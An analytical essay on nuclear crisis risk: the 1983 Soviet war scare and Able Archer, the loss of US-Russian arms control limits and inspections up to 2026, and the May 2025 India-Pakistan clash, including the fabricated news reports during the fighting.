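The Soviet calculation was probably wrong. The Pershing II had a range of 1,800 kilometres and could not have reached Moscow from West Germany, but sources in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance in Eastern Europe, put its range at 2,500 kilometres. NATO was responding to a Soviet missile, but Soviet planners saw a weapon for killing their leaders before they could respond. This security dilemma made a first strike look more useful than it was.

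### Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Andropov was still head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service. He told a KGB conference that the new American government was actively preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. The KGB then set up Operation RYAN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", to detect the preparations. Soviet commanders of that generation remembered the German surprise attack of 1941 and did not intend to miss the signs again.

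Soviet intelligence expected that a government about to start a nuclear war would give itself away. Miles lists signs the KGB considered, including unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials suddenly leaving dinners and balls, blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock, and museums closing to move their collections to safety.

In February 1983 KGB headquarters gave its London station and others in NATO countries a standing order to look for such preparations. The stations had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing, which the Advisory Board says the KGB had never required before. Much of what outsiders know about the London station comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer there who was secretly working for Britain. The officers handling RYAN did not believe an attack was near, but the rules required them to pass on alarming information even if they did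 not believe it. Their reports to Moscow usually included no context or specific source.

In March 1984 the London station sent a top-priority cable about a cruise missile exercise it had read about in a British newspaper. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. Headquarters praised London's report on a local blood donor campaign as especially interesting. The Board called this a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which frightened leaders demanded more reports, which then frightened them further.

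A rough calculation shows why the missing sources mattered. Suppose an analyst in Moscow initially puts the chance of an attack at one in a thousand, and a certain kind of sighting is three times as likely before an attack as in normal times. Ten independent sightings would multiply the odds by about 59,000 and make an attack 98% likely. But if all ten reports came from the same newspaper story, the analyst should count them once, and the chance of an attack would be only about three in a thousand. Without the sources, nobody in Moscow could tell whether the reports were independent. A summary written by an AI system could also hide whether its reports share a source.

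The best examples of this cycle date from the spring of 1984, after the most dangerous weeks had passed. They show how RYAN could create alarm, but not how much of it reached the Politburo, the small group that ran the country. Gordievsky himself said that Soviet intelligence professionals did not take the system seriously.

### The computer model

According to the Advisory Board, the KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. The model contained 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data. Its designers set American power at 100 and thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60 and dangerously weak below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45.

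A falling score cannot show whether an attack will come next week. It is more likely to encourage a preventive war, since it gives leaders reason to expect that they will be weaker later. According to one report to the Board, the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of its score dropping below 40. But the Board found no sign that the Politburo had based any plans on the model, and admitted that the model's influence was "not clear."

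Miles doubts that a computer had any influence in 1983. A month before NATO's exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, Vladimir Kryuchkov, told his East German allies that the "central and fundamental decisions" about RYAN were still to come. RYAN's designers did not settle on a final list of 292 indicators until 1986. The East German spy chief Markus Wolf thought RYAN was a "burdensome waste of time."

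The two accounts may partly describe different things, because the Board concentrates on a 1970s model of national power and Miles on a later system for sorting indicators. Miles is convincing about the computer, but he goes too far in treating RYAN in 1983 as little more than a research project, since KGB officers abroad were already collecting indicators, whether or not a computer processed them.

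### An airliner and a false alarm

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Kryuchkov said privately that the Soviet side had been "absolutely convinced" it was a spy plane. Reagan's government used the incident to condemn the Soviet Union, and Soviet officials reportedly concluded that Washington had engineered it to make the new missiles easier to deploy. Andropov wrote that recent events had ended any illusion that American policy might improve. Russian memoirs usually describe this as the most dangerous moment of the period.

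On 26 September the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. Miles writes that Petrov dismissed the alarm immediately and that the General Staff in Moscow accepted his conclusion straight away. In the popular version, told in The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, Petrov broke protocol by not telling his superiors and so averted a panicked retaliation. Miles's version is probably the better one because he relies on Petrov and on the commander of Soviet missile defences.

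Miles also argues that generals who expected an attack would have challenged Petrov. That may be so, but Oko was only a year old, and the generals may have distrusted it. Petrov's job allowed him to say that the system was wrong, but a KGB officer in London who thought a RYAN report was nonsense still had to send it.

### Able Archer

Every autumn NATO held a series of exercises that ended with Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO launched an all-out attack after a few nuclear strikes failed to stop them. The main part of the exercise ran from 7 to 11 November, though according to some accounts it began several days earlier.

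The 1983 exercise differed from earlier ones in ways Soviet listeners could notice. According to a British intelligence report republished by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, NATO had substantially changed its procedures and message formats. The exercise also simulated the whole move from normal readiness to general alert, whereas earlier versions had started at general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with dummy warheads. Soviet planners expected a real attack to begin under cover of an exercise, partly because their own plans worked that way. In 1968 they had used exercises to move troops into Czechoslovakia before crushing the country's reform movement.

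The most detailed account of what Soviet forces did comes from Leonard Perroots, then head of intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe. He wrote it in January 1989, and it appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021). By the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany were on heightened alert. Each regiment had orders to arm one squadron and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment obeyed, at least 108 aircraft were armed and ready. One squadron asked to leave off its radar-jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem, and Perroots's analysts guessed that it was loading weapons it had never carried before.

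In Poland, the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." The Advisory Board adds that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet commanders stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible available for combat. But there was no general mobilisation, and American intelligence saw no comparable alert in the Soviet Union's strategic nuclear forces.

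Perroots learned of the East German alert on 5 November. He told his commander, General Billy Minter, that there was not enough evidence to put American aircraft on a real alert in response. The report about Poland was not issued until 2 December. Perroots later wrote that if he had known everything at the time, "I am uncertain what advice I would have given."

### How frightened were the Soviet leaders?

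American intelligence estimates in May and August 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The Advisory Board rejected this conclusion in 1990, after reading hundreds of documents and interviewing more than 75 American and British officials. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to judge how worried they were. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) calls the Board's report the strongest evidence yet that the danger was real, because the Board could see all the American intelligence files.

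Miles objects that American files show only what Americans believed about the Soviet leadership, and that most accounts of the scare go back to Gordievsky. He looked at records from Warsaw Pact countries. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance and did not think it reflected NATO's real intentions. Their best spy at NATO headquarters, Rainer Rupp, reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers said they were listening to NATO's nuclear communications and would have recognised an order to fire. The Politburo discussed domestic matters when it met on 15 November. Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff and several other historians have also challenged the idea of a near miss.

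Miles makes a strong case that the Soviet Union was not planning a strike, but a weaker one that its commanders were calm. Perroots pointed out that Gordievsky knew nothing about the air force alert, so the evidence for it does not depend on him. Miles accepts that some units went on alert, but sees this as a routine response to a large NATO exercise and a signal that Soviet forces were ready. He also argues that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the stage of nuclear use, when a frightened government would have kept its forces on alert. The Board says only that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November. According to Perroots, American photographs from about the 9th showed fully armed fighters at a base in East Germany. The released records do not establish whether the alert ended on the 9th or up to two days later, which matters a great deal to Miles's argument.

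Soviet officials' later denials also call for some caution. In 1991 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who had been a senior general in 1983, insisted that "war was not considered imminent." Yet the Board cites a report that in 1984 he called war "imminent" and compared the situation to the weeks before the German attack in 1941.

Soviet leaders may also have used the fear for political ends. In its reply to Perroots, the CIA suggested that Andropov had played up the American threat to win the army's support for his rise to power. Other analysts thought the Soviet Union wanted its preparations to be seen, so that Washington would soften its policy. But William Casey, the CIA director, pointed out in June 1984 that many of the preparations were expensive. That March, for example, the Politburo had decided not to send military trucks and soldiers to help with the harvest. This resembles Fearon's point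 that a costly action is more believable than words. The Board also found that Soviet commanders had tried to hide many of their moves, which makes it less likely that they were putting on a show for Washington.

The most likely explanation is that some Soviet commanders took precautions against an attack they thought unlikely, while the political leaders were not close to ordering a strike. The released records cannot prove this. The KGB's archives remain largely closed, and a British report on the episode is still secret. One CIA study obtained by the National Security Archive acknowledges uncertainty about how far the scare reflected "a real fear of imminent nuclear war."

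Even some of the published evidence was later withdrawn. The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* reports that the volume containing Perroots's account was posted online in 2021, taken down in 2022 and reposted in January 2025 without those pages. The National Security Archive published copies that November.

The Board's most useful criticism was that analysts should ask both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. This criticism holds whoever is right about 1983. If the Soviet fear was real and the Americans dismissed it, they might hold an exercise that provoked an attack. Mistaking a fake fear for a real one would do less harm. It could still do some if it led NATO to give up deploying its missiles, which Reagan suspected was the Soviet aim. But NATO could have explained its exercises in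 advance and deployed the missiles anyway.

### Why there was no war

In November 1983 neither side had a demand it was prepared to fight over. Nobody had set a deadline, so Soviet commanders could wait for the exercise to finish. In 1914, by contrast, Austria-Hungary wanted to fight Serbia, and in 1967 Israel faced a closed strait and could not keep its army mobilised for long.

Fear of retaliation also remained a restraint. The Advisory Board estimated that after a surprise American attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that its war plans required. Soviet planners would have considered that a disaster, but it still meant about 1,500 warheads landing on the United States and its allies. Even Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, one of the gloomiest Soviet commanders, wrote in September 1983 that only "suicides" would bet on a first strike.

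Spies partly replaced the lost diplomatic contact, giving each side information that did not depend on the other government's word. Rupp could tell the East that NATO was not preparing for war, and Gordievsky could tell the West that Moscow feared NATO might be.

Perroots's decision is harder to count as a restraint, because he made it without knowing about the nuclear preparations in Poland. With better information, he might have recommended a real American alert, which would have given Soviet commanders actual evidence for the attack they were watching for. Each side would then have been reacting to the other's precautions. This is the clearest way the episode could have led to a war neither government wanted, even if Soviet leaders had not decided in advance to strike first.

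The peaceful outcome does not show how large that risk was, because peace was likely whether the chance of war that week was 1% or 10%. The outcome does, however, count against the idea that losing contact and warning time makes war probable even when neither side has much to gain from fighting.

### Restoring contact

On 18 November, a week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the Americans should reassure them. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had discussed a small group of experts who could help open new channels to Moscow. In January 1984 Reagan gave a more conciliatory speech. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later said that Reagan had always planned to build up American strength first and negotiate afterwards, and that the war scare had not changed his policy. Neither Reagan's diary nor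 his daily intelligence briefings mentioned Able Archer.

The change in Moscow took longer. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the arms talks in Geneva when the new missiles arrived, and Andropov vowed that they would stay away until NATO removed the missiles. He died in February 1984. That November his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, dropped the condition and agreed to resume talks in January 1985. Reagan met the next Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in November 1985, and in 1987 they signed a treaty, since abandoned, that banned these missiles and let each side inspect the other's compliance.

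Other changes were smaller. On 24 November 1983 the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft that strayed across the border. By March 1984 some American officials wanted to warn Moscow before future nuclear exercises. RYAN had lost its urgency by 1985. When an officer visiting from London raised the subject in Moscow that year, he got only a Russian swear word in reply. But the KGB did not shut RYAN down until late 1991, about a month before the Soviet Union collapsed.

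## Nuclear arms control, 2002 to 2026: limits and inspections that ended

The last binding limits on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons ended on 5 February 2026, when the New START treaty expired. Washington and Moscow had accepted limits of some kind on these weapons for most of the time since 1972, and after the fears of the early 1980s they also let inspectors visit each other's missile bases. Those inspections stopped in 2020. Nobody knows yet what the loss of these restraints will lead to.

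### Five agreements

| Agreement | What it did | How it ended | Reason given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Limited defences against long-range missiles | The United States left in June 2002 | It wanted defences against "rogue states" and terrorists |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | Banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The United States left in August 2019 | Russia had deployed a banned cruise missile |
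| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty (1990) | Capped tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe | Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and left in November 2023; NATO members then suspended it | Russia objected to NATO's expansion |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Allowed unarmed observation flights | The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021 | Washington blamed Russian limits on flights; Moscow blamed the American exit |
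| New START (2010) | Limited long-range nuclear weapons | Russia suspended it in February 2023; it expired in February 2026 | Russia cited American support for Ukraine; the United States wanted a new deal that included China |

The 1972 treaty limited defences because a state that can shoot down missiles has less to fear from retaliation and may be more tempted to strike first. Moscow had warned that an American withdrawal would be grounds for leaving START, a 1991 treaty that cut long-range weapons. But Russia stayed in START after the United States withdrew in 2002, and later negotiated another treaty, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* points out.

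Russia may have been slow to react to American missile defences. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo as answers to them. Russia's Foreign Ministry also lists those defences among its reasons for suspending New START.

The end of the intermediate-range treaty had a clearer effect. Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that American missiles of the banned type were close to deployment (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). Russia has also built a new missile of this type, the Oreshnik. But according to the United States, Russia had broken the ban while it was still in force, so the arms race had started before the treaty ended.

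### What New START did

Each side could deploy at most 1,550 warheads and 700 long-range missiles and bombers. A third limit, of 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, made it harder to keep spare launchers for a sudden build-up. The treaty counted the actual warheads on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead, even if it could carry 16 or more, because both countries normally kept their bomber weapons in storage.

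Twice a year the two governments exchanged figures for their forces, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. They also notified each other when a missile changed its status or location. For example, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk, so American analysts knew when and where to point their satellites. By April 2022 the two sides had exchanged 23,609 notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War*. The United States then had 1,515 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,474.

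Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, and in 2011 both used all of them. Together they had made 328 by the time inspections stopped. Ten of the 18 could be at bases with deployed weapons. The hosts at these bases declared how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

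Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but checking them at random would have given a government planning to cheat a substantial risk of being caught. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, ten random checks would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of them, and thirty checks over three years would have about a 96% chance.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank sceptical of New START, called the treaty's verification system the weakest since that of the SALT II treaty of 1979. It was simpler than START's. START had required both sides to share data from nearly all their missile tests, but New START required data from no more than five a year. However, New START also required each side to declare the actual number of warheads on each missile and let inspectors check it, whereas START had assigned each type of missile a set number.

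### From a pause to an expiry

The United States and Russia agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. According to the analyst Shannon Bugos, they began discussing how to restart them in mid-2021 but could not agree. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to admit an American team, complaining that sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling. The U.S. State Department (2023) replied that it had been ready to receive them since June 2022.

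Putin suspended New START in February 2023 but promised to keep to its numerical limits. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and over the next few months the United States did the same. The US government considered its response a lawful way to put pressure on Russia, but the response also left Russian planners with less information about American forces and more reason to overestimate them.

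In September 2025 Putin offered to keep the limits for a year after the treaty expired, without inspections, if the United States did too. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but in January 2026 he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires." The *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) said that Washington had never formally replied and that both countries were now "in principle free to choose their next steps."

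The day after the treaty expired, DiNanno correctly told the conference in Geneva that the treaty's text allowed no further extension. But Putin had proposed an informal promise of the kind both governments had been keeping since 2023. DiNanno's real objection was that the limits no longer suited the United States. He called the expiry "the end of U.S. unilateral restraint" and said the president could now order an expansion of American forces.

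### Ten months without limits

American and Russian officials reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding at talks in Abu Dhabi as New START was expiring. RFE/RL quoted the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, saying both sides would "act responsibly" and start negotiations soon. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would respect the old limits for as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no such "gentlemen's agreement" (*No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*), and the United States had made no promise to match Russia's.

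The negotiations had still not begun by late September, when Peskov said they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. Their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but contains no limits. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

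The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient." The association campaigns for arms treaties, so its disappointment is unsurprising, but its account of what the leaders agreed matches the declaration's text. In December there were still no two-country or three-country negotiations on limits.

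Neither government now publishes its warhead totals. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites a 2025 estimate of about 1,718 deployed Russian warheads. This does not show that Russia broke the treaty's limit of 1,550, because independent estimates count the weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted one warhead per bomber. The estimate is also too old to show what either side has done since February.

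### What satellites can and cannot count

The two countries now have to estimate each other's forces with satellites, intercepted signals and spies. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of American, Russian and German experts, thinks each can probably still count the other's missiles, launchers and heavy bombers with fairly high confidence. Warheads are harder to count because they sit under a missile's nose cone.

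Each of the 400 American land-based missiles carries one warhead, but about half could carry three, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. A Russian analyst looking at satellite pictures of the silos could believe they held anywhere from 400 to 800 warheads. At a Senate hearing in February, Senator Elizabeth Warren described how both sides respond to such uncertainty: "We usually have to assume the worst, and our enemies do the same" (transcript from Warren's office, 2026).

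The loss of inspections and data has so far left fairly small gaps in American intelligence on Russia's nuclear forces. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) covers 2024. By the end of that year, the United States had gone more than four years without an inspection and almost two without Russian data. The department had "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. It thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, but could not confirm this. It acknowledged that some doubt would have remained even with full inspections and data.

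The gaps are likely to grow as more time passes since the last inspections. New START also banned each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other monitoring equipment. That ban lapsed with the treaty, and the Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) reports concerns that jamming could follow.

### Building against the top of the estimate

Suppose two states each have 1,550 warheads, and each wants only to match the other. Each can estimate the other's total only to within 10%, so to be safe its planners match the top of the estimate. Since the other side might have 1,705 warheads, each builds up to that number. The top of the next estimate is then 1,876.

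The second column below shows the result. In the third, inspections have cut the error to 1%. In the last column the error is still 10%, but each side feels it has to make up only half of any gap between 1,550 and the top of its estimate.

| Round | Match fully, 10% error | Match fully, 1% error | Match half, 10% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 |
| 1 | 1,705 | 1,566 | 1,628 |
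| 3 | 2,063 | 1,597 | 1,694 |
| 5 | 2,496 | 1,629 | 1,714 |

If both sides match each other fully, each adds more than 900 warheads in five rounds, even though neither wants an advantage. Better information slows the growth a lot without stopping it. A ceiling that both sides trust stops it, because planners can use 1,550 warheads instead of the top of an estimate. In the last column, the growth levels off by itself at about 1,722. Whether uncertainty leads to an arms race therefore depends heavily on how closely each government thinks it must match the other.

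The example exaggerates the speed. The State Department's findings suggest that the error in 2024 was well below 10%, and adding warheads takes time. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and, realistically, 400 to 500 to its submarines. Loading the submarines would take many months because each has to return to port. Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Both countries could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers much faster. The United States could do so within days or weeks. The federation considers a full build-up highly unlikely but thinks some increases are possible.

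Gradual increases are still a problem if each side's preparations look like a head start to the other. In July 2025, while New START was still in force, Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine launch tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty. The work was to begin after 1 March 2026. Russian planners have to decide whether this is a precaution or the start of a build-up.

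### Would more warheads make war more likely?

A believer in deterrence could still doubt that the loss of limits and inspections makes war more likely. An American missile submarine has 20 working launch tubes and an average of four or five warheads per missile, so a single boat that survived an attack could deliver about 90 warheads. Adding 500 Russian warheads would not help Russia find the submarines at sea. In the terms of the bargaining model, the first-strike advantage stays close to zero however many warheads each side has, at least while submarines can hide. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that AI-enabled targeting could expose nuclear forces to attack. Fear of retaliation remained a restraint in 1983, even though a surprise attack would have left the Soviet Union with far fewer warheads than its war plans required.

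This argument seems right about a deliberate attack in calm conditions. It is weaker in a crisis, when leaders need to know whether the other side is loading bombers to signal resolve or to use them. It also does not explain why both governments care so much about numbers if any surviving submarine is enough. DiNanno called Russia's lead in short-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", which suggests he does not think a secure retaliatory force is all that matters.

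Critics of the treaty also argue that it was already hollow. Weaver (2025), in *Is extending the New START limits in the US national security interest?*, charges that Russia has violated at least nine arms control agreements under Putin. The treaty also left out the thousands of short-range weapons that DiNanno complained about. These points are a good reason to want a broader treaty with inspections, but a weaker reason to refuse Putin's offer. Refusing it did not bring back inspections or limit the short-range weapons, and the State Department had found no large breach of the limits Russia was offering to keep.

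China's buildup is the more serious objection. In *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio writes that China's arsenal has grown from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and is on course to exceed 1,000 by 2030. No treaty has ever limited China's warheads. If an American government wanted to match Russia and China together, it would need more than 1,550 warheads.

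If the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on as many as the United States, no set of numbers can satisfy both while China has any warheads. The race can end only if the United States or Russia gives up its demand, or if China accepts limits. China says the two larger powers must cut first.

Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, argued that China was the reason to accept Putin's offer, because the United States could use the extra year to prepare for a larger force without also facing a rapid Russian build-up. Opponents replied that one renewal would lead to another, and that the United States needed to start loading more warheads because the work might take years. Gottemoeller is obviously attached to her treaty, but she has the better argument about a single year, since the limits applied to deployed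 warheads and did not forbid preparations. Opponents also hoped that ending the limits would give Washington more leverage over China. Ten months later, China had agreed to a dialogue on risks but to nothing about numbers. That is too little time to settle the matter, but the results so far do not support the opponents.

### The channels that remain

Some older arrangements do not depend on New START. The hotline between Washington and Moscow dates from 1963. A 1988 agreement requires each side to notify the other at least 24 hours before it tests a long-range missile, and a 1989 agreement requires notice of major exercises of nuclear forces. When the two governments stopped exchanging treaty data in 2023, both said they would keep sending launch notices. These go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in both capitals that also handled the New START notifications.

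These channels deal with dangers like that of 1983, when one side might have mistaken an exercise or a technical fault for an attack. They do much less about mistrust that builds slowly, because a notice of a missile test gives no information about the warheads on missiles in silos. They also do not replace the treaty's joint commission, where officials met twice a year to argue about each other's compliance. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held talks since 2010, but these have produced no limits.

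### Who meant what, and what would have happened anyway

Russia refused inspections to punish the United States for helping Ukraine. American leaders let the limits expire because they wanted a free hand against China and hoped for a better deal. Moscow's envoy in Geneva told Sputnik, in *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), that Washington wanted to use its capacity to expand its arsenal quickly. DiNanno did list this as an option, but as a response to what Russia and China were doing. Neither government removed these restraints to bring war closer, but both knew the risks. Russia credited the treaty with discouraging an arms race in its own statement, and American officials had heard Gottemoeller's warning before the treaty expired.

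The main rival explanation is that the treaty's collapse was a symptom of the war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal, which would have pushed Washington and Moscow towards larger forces with or without inspectors. Good evidence supports this on the American side. In 2023, while the limits still applied, a bipartisan congressional commission recommended preparing to deploy more warheads because the United States would soon face two large nuclear rivals.

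U.S. intelligence estimates of Russia's arsenal would help distinguish the two explanations. If the United States adds warheads while its intelligence agencies still believe that Russia has about 1,550, China is the more likely cause. If it adds them because those agencies can no longer tell how many Russia has, the loss of inspections will have mattered. A Russian government that can no longer count American warheads will face the same choice about whether to add its own.

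## India and Pakistan, 2019 to 2025: cut ties, drones and fabricated news

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fired missiles and drones at each other for four days in their most serious clash in decades. They had already cut most of their trade and diplomatic contact. The United States and Russia have also lost restraints, in their case arms limits and inspections, but have so far not fought each other. During the fighting between India and Pakistan, television channels and social media accounts in both countries reported victories that never happened, and illustrated some of them with AI-made pictures and video.

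### What was already gone

In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops at Pulwama in Kashmir, a region that both India and Pakistan claim. A militant group based in Pakistan said it was responsible. *A Computational Analysis of Polarization on Indian and Pakistani Social Media* (2020) reports that India withdrew the trade status that gave Pakistan's exports better terms, then bombed a camp inside Pakistan. Pakistan's air force struck back the next day. Pakistan captured an Indian pilot and returned him on 1 March, which its prime minister called a gesture of peace.

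That August India ended the special status of the part of Kashmir it governs. Pakistan responded by suspending trade and expelling India's ambassador, and in 2020 the two embassies lost half their staff. One restraint improved in February 2021, when the two armies agreed to stop firing across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. They mostly kept to this until early 2025.

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-run Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of sponsoring the attack. Pakistan denied it and suggested that India had staged the killings. On 23 April India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty of 1960, which gives it three of the region's rivers and Pakistan the other three. It also cancelled visas, expelled diplomats and closed the main land crossing. Pakistan then closed its airspace to Indian airlines, stopped all trade with India and threatened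 to suspend every other agreement between the two countries.

The water treaty had survived all earlier crises between India and Pakistan. India suspended it as a punishment, but Pakistan announced that it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war, so the suspension also gave the two countries something new to fight over.

India and Pakistan also had no trusted way to establish who was behind the attack. Pakistan offered to join a neutral investigation and India refused. Mhairi McClafferty interviewed 30 experts, former diplomats and former officers from both countries for *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (2026). Some of the Indians traced India's refusal to the 2008 attack on Mumbai. India says it gave Pakistan evidence against the organisers of that attack and that Pakistan did little with it.

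### Four days of fighting

The fullest early account is the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 7 May, India hit nine sites that it said terrorists used. Seven were in or near Kashmir, and India seems to have attacked these with guided artillery shells and drones. It used cruise missiles and glide bombs on the other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, in Pakistan's heartland of Punjab. India had not struck so deep in Punjab since the 1971 war.

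India avoided Pakistani military targets and called its strikes "non-escalatory". Pakistan shot down several Indian planes within hours, perhaps because India's air force had not first attacked Pakistan's air defences.

The fighting could have ended there, with each side able to claim a success. But that night Pakistan apparently sent drones towards 15 places in India. On the morning of 8 May India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars with Israeli-made drones, and said it was replying "in the same domain, with the same intensity". Pakistan denied having sent any drones, so its public saw India's attack as new and unprovoked. Much the same happened the next night.

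Shortly after midnight on 10 May, India shot down something near Sirsa, 130 kilometres from the border. Indian newspapers identified it as a Pakistani ballistic missile. About two hours later, India began striking 11 military sites across Pakistan, most of them air bases. Pakistan fired larger drones at Indian bases, along with short-range ballistic missiles, which it had never before used against India.

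One of the bases India hit was Nur Khan, just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said this strike "left us with no option but to retaliate", according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. His claim is doubtful, because a Pakistani military spokesman had rejected calls for de-escalation the evening before and promised to respond to India. If the object over Sirsa was a Pakistani missile, Pakistan had already launched its response when India struck the bases.

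Fewer than 200 people died in the four days, more than 50 of them in firing across the Line of Control. The two governments still disagree about much of what happened.

| | India's account | Pakistan's account | Clary's reading of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths in the strikes of 7 May | Over 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Few militants were likely to be there, since Pakistan had ample warning |
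| Indian planes lost on 7 May | At first neither confirmed nor denied any | Six | Some evidence for up to four |
| Pakistani drone attacks, 7 to 9 May | Several hundred, with little damage | None | Indian air defences were certainly firing on both nights |
| Damage to Indian bases on 10 May | Limited, at four places | Major, at 15 air bases | No clear sign of serious damage in satellite images |

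### How the ceasefire came about

On 8 May the American vice president, JD Vance, called the war "fundamentally none of our business". The next evening, Indian time, he phoned Prime Minister Narendra Modi to warn of dramatic escalation, after American officials had received intelligence they described as alarming. McClafferty cites a Wall Street Journal report that intelligence received on 9 May suggested India had fired a BrahMos cruise missile at Pakistan, and that officials feared the crisis could turn nuclear. The New York Times linked their fears to the strike on Nur Khan, but Vance called Modi several hours before that strike.

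At 7:30 a.m. Pakistani time on 10 May, Reuters reported that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was planned. In the meantime, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, appears to have persuaded Pakistan's army chief, General Asim Munir, to seek a ceasefire.

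India wanted any ceasefire offer to come through the hotline between the two armies' directors of military operations. The Pakistani director called at 9:15 a.m. Indian time and got no answer. The two directors spoke at 1:15 p.m. and agreed at 3:30 to stop fighting at 5.

President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire at 5:25 and credited American mediation. India's announcement did not mention the United States. Trump later said he had offered both countries trade concessions, which India denies. If he is right, an economic restraint helped end the fighting, but it came from each country's trade with the United States, not from their trade with each other.

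### Invented victories

Several Indian news channels reported that Munir was under arrest after a coup and that Indian troops had taken Islamabad. Others reported a naval attack on the port of Karachi, using a picture from a 2023 exercise, and an Indian government minister shared it. None of these things had happened. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected these and many other examples in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, a study for the Center for the Study of Organized Hate in Washington.

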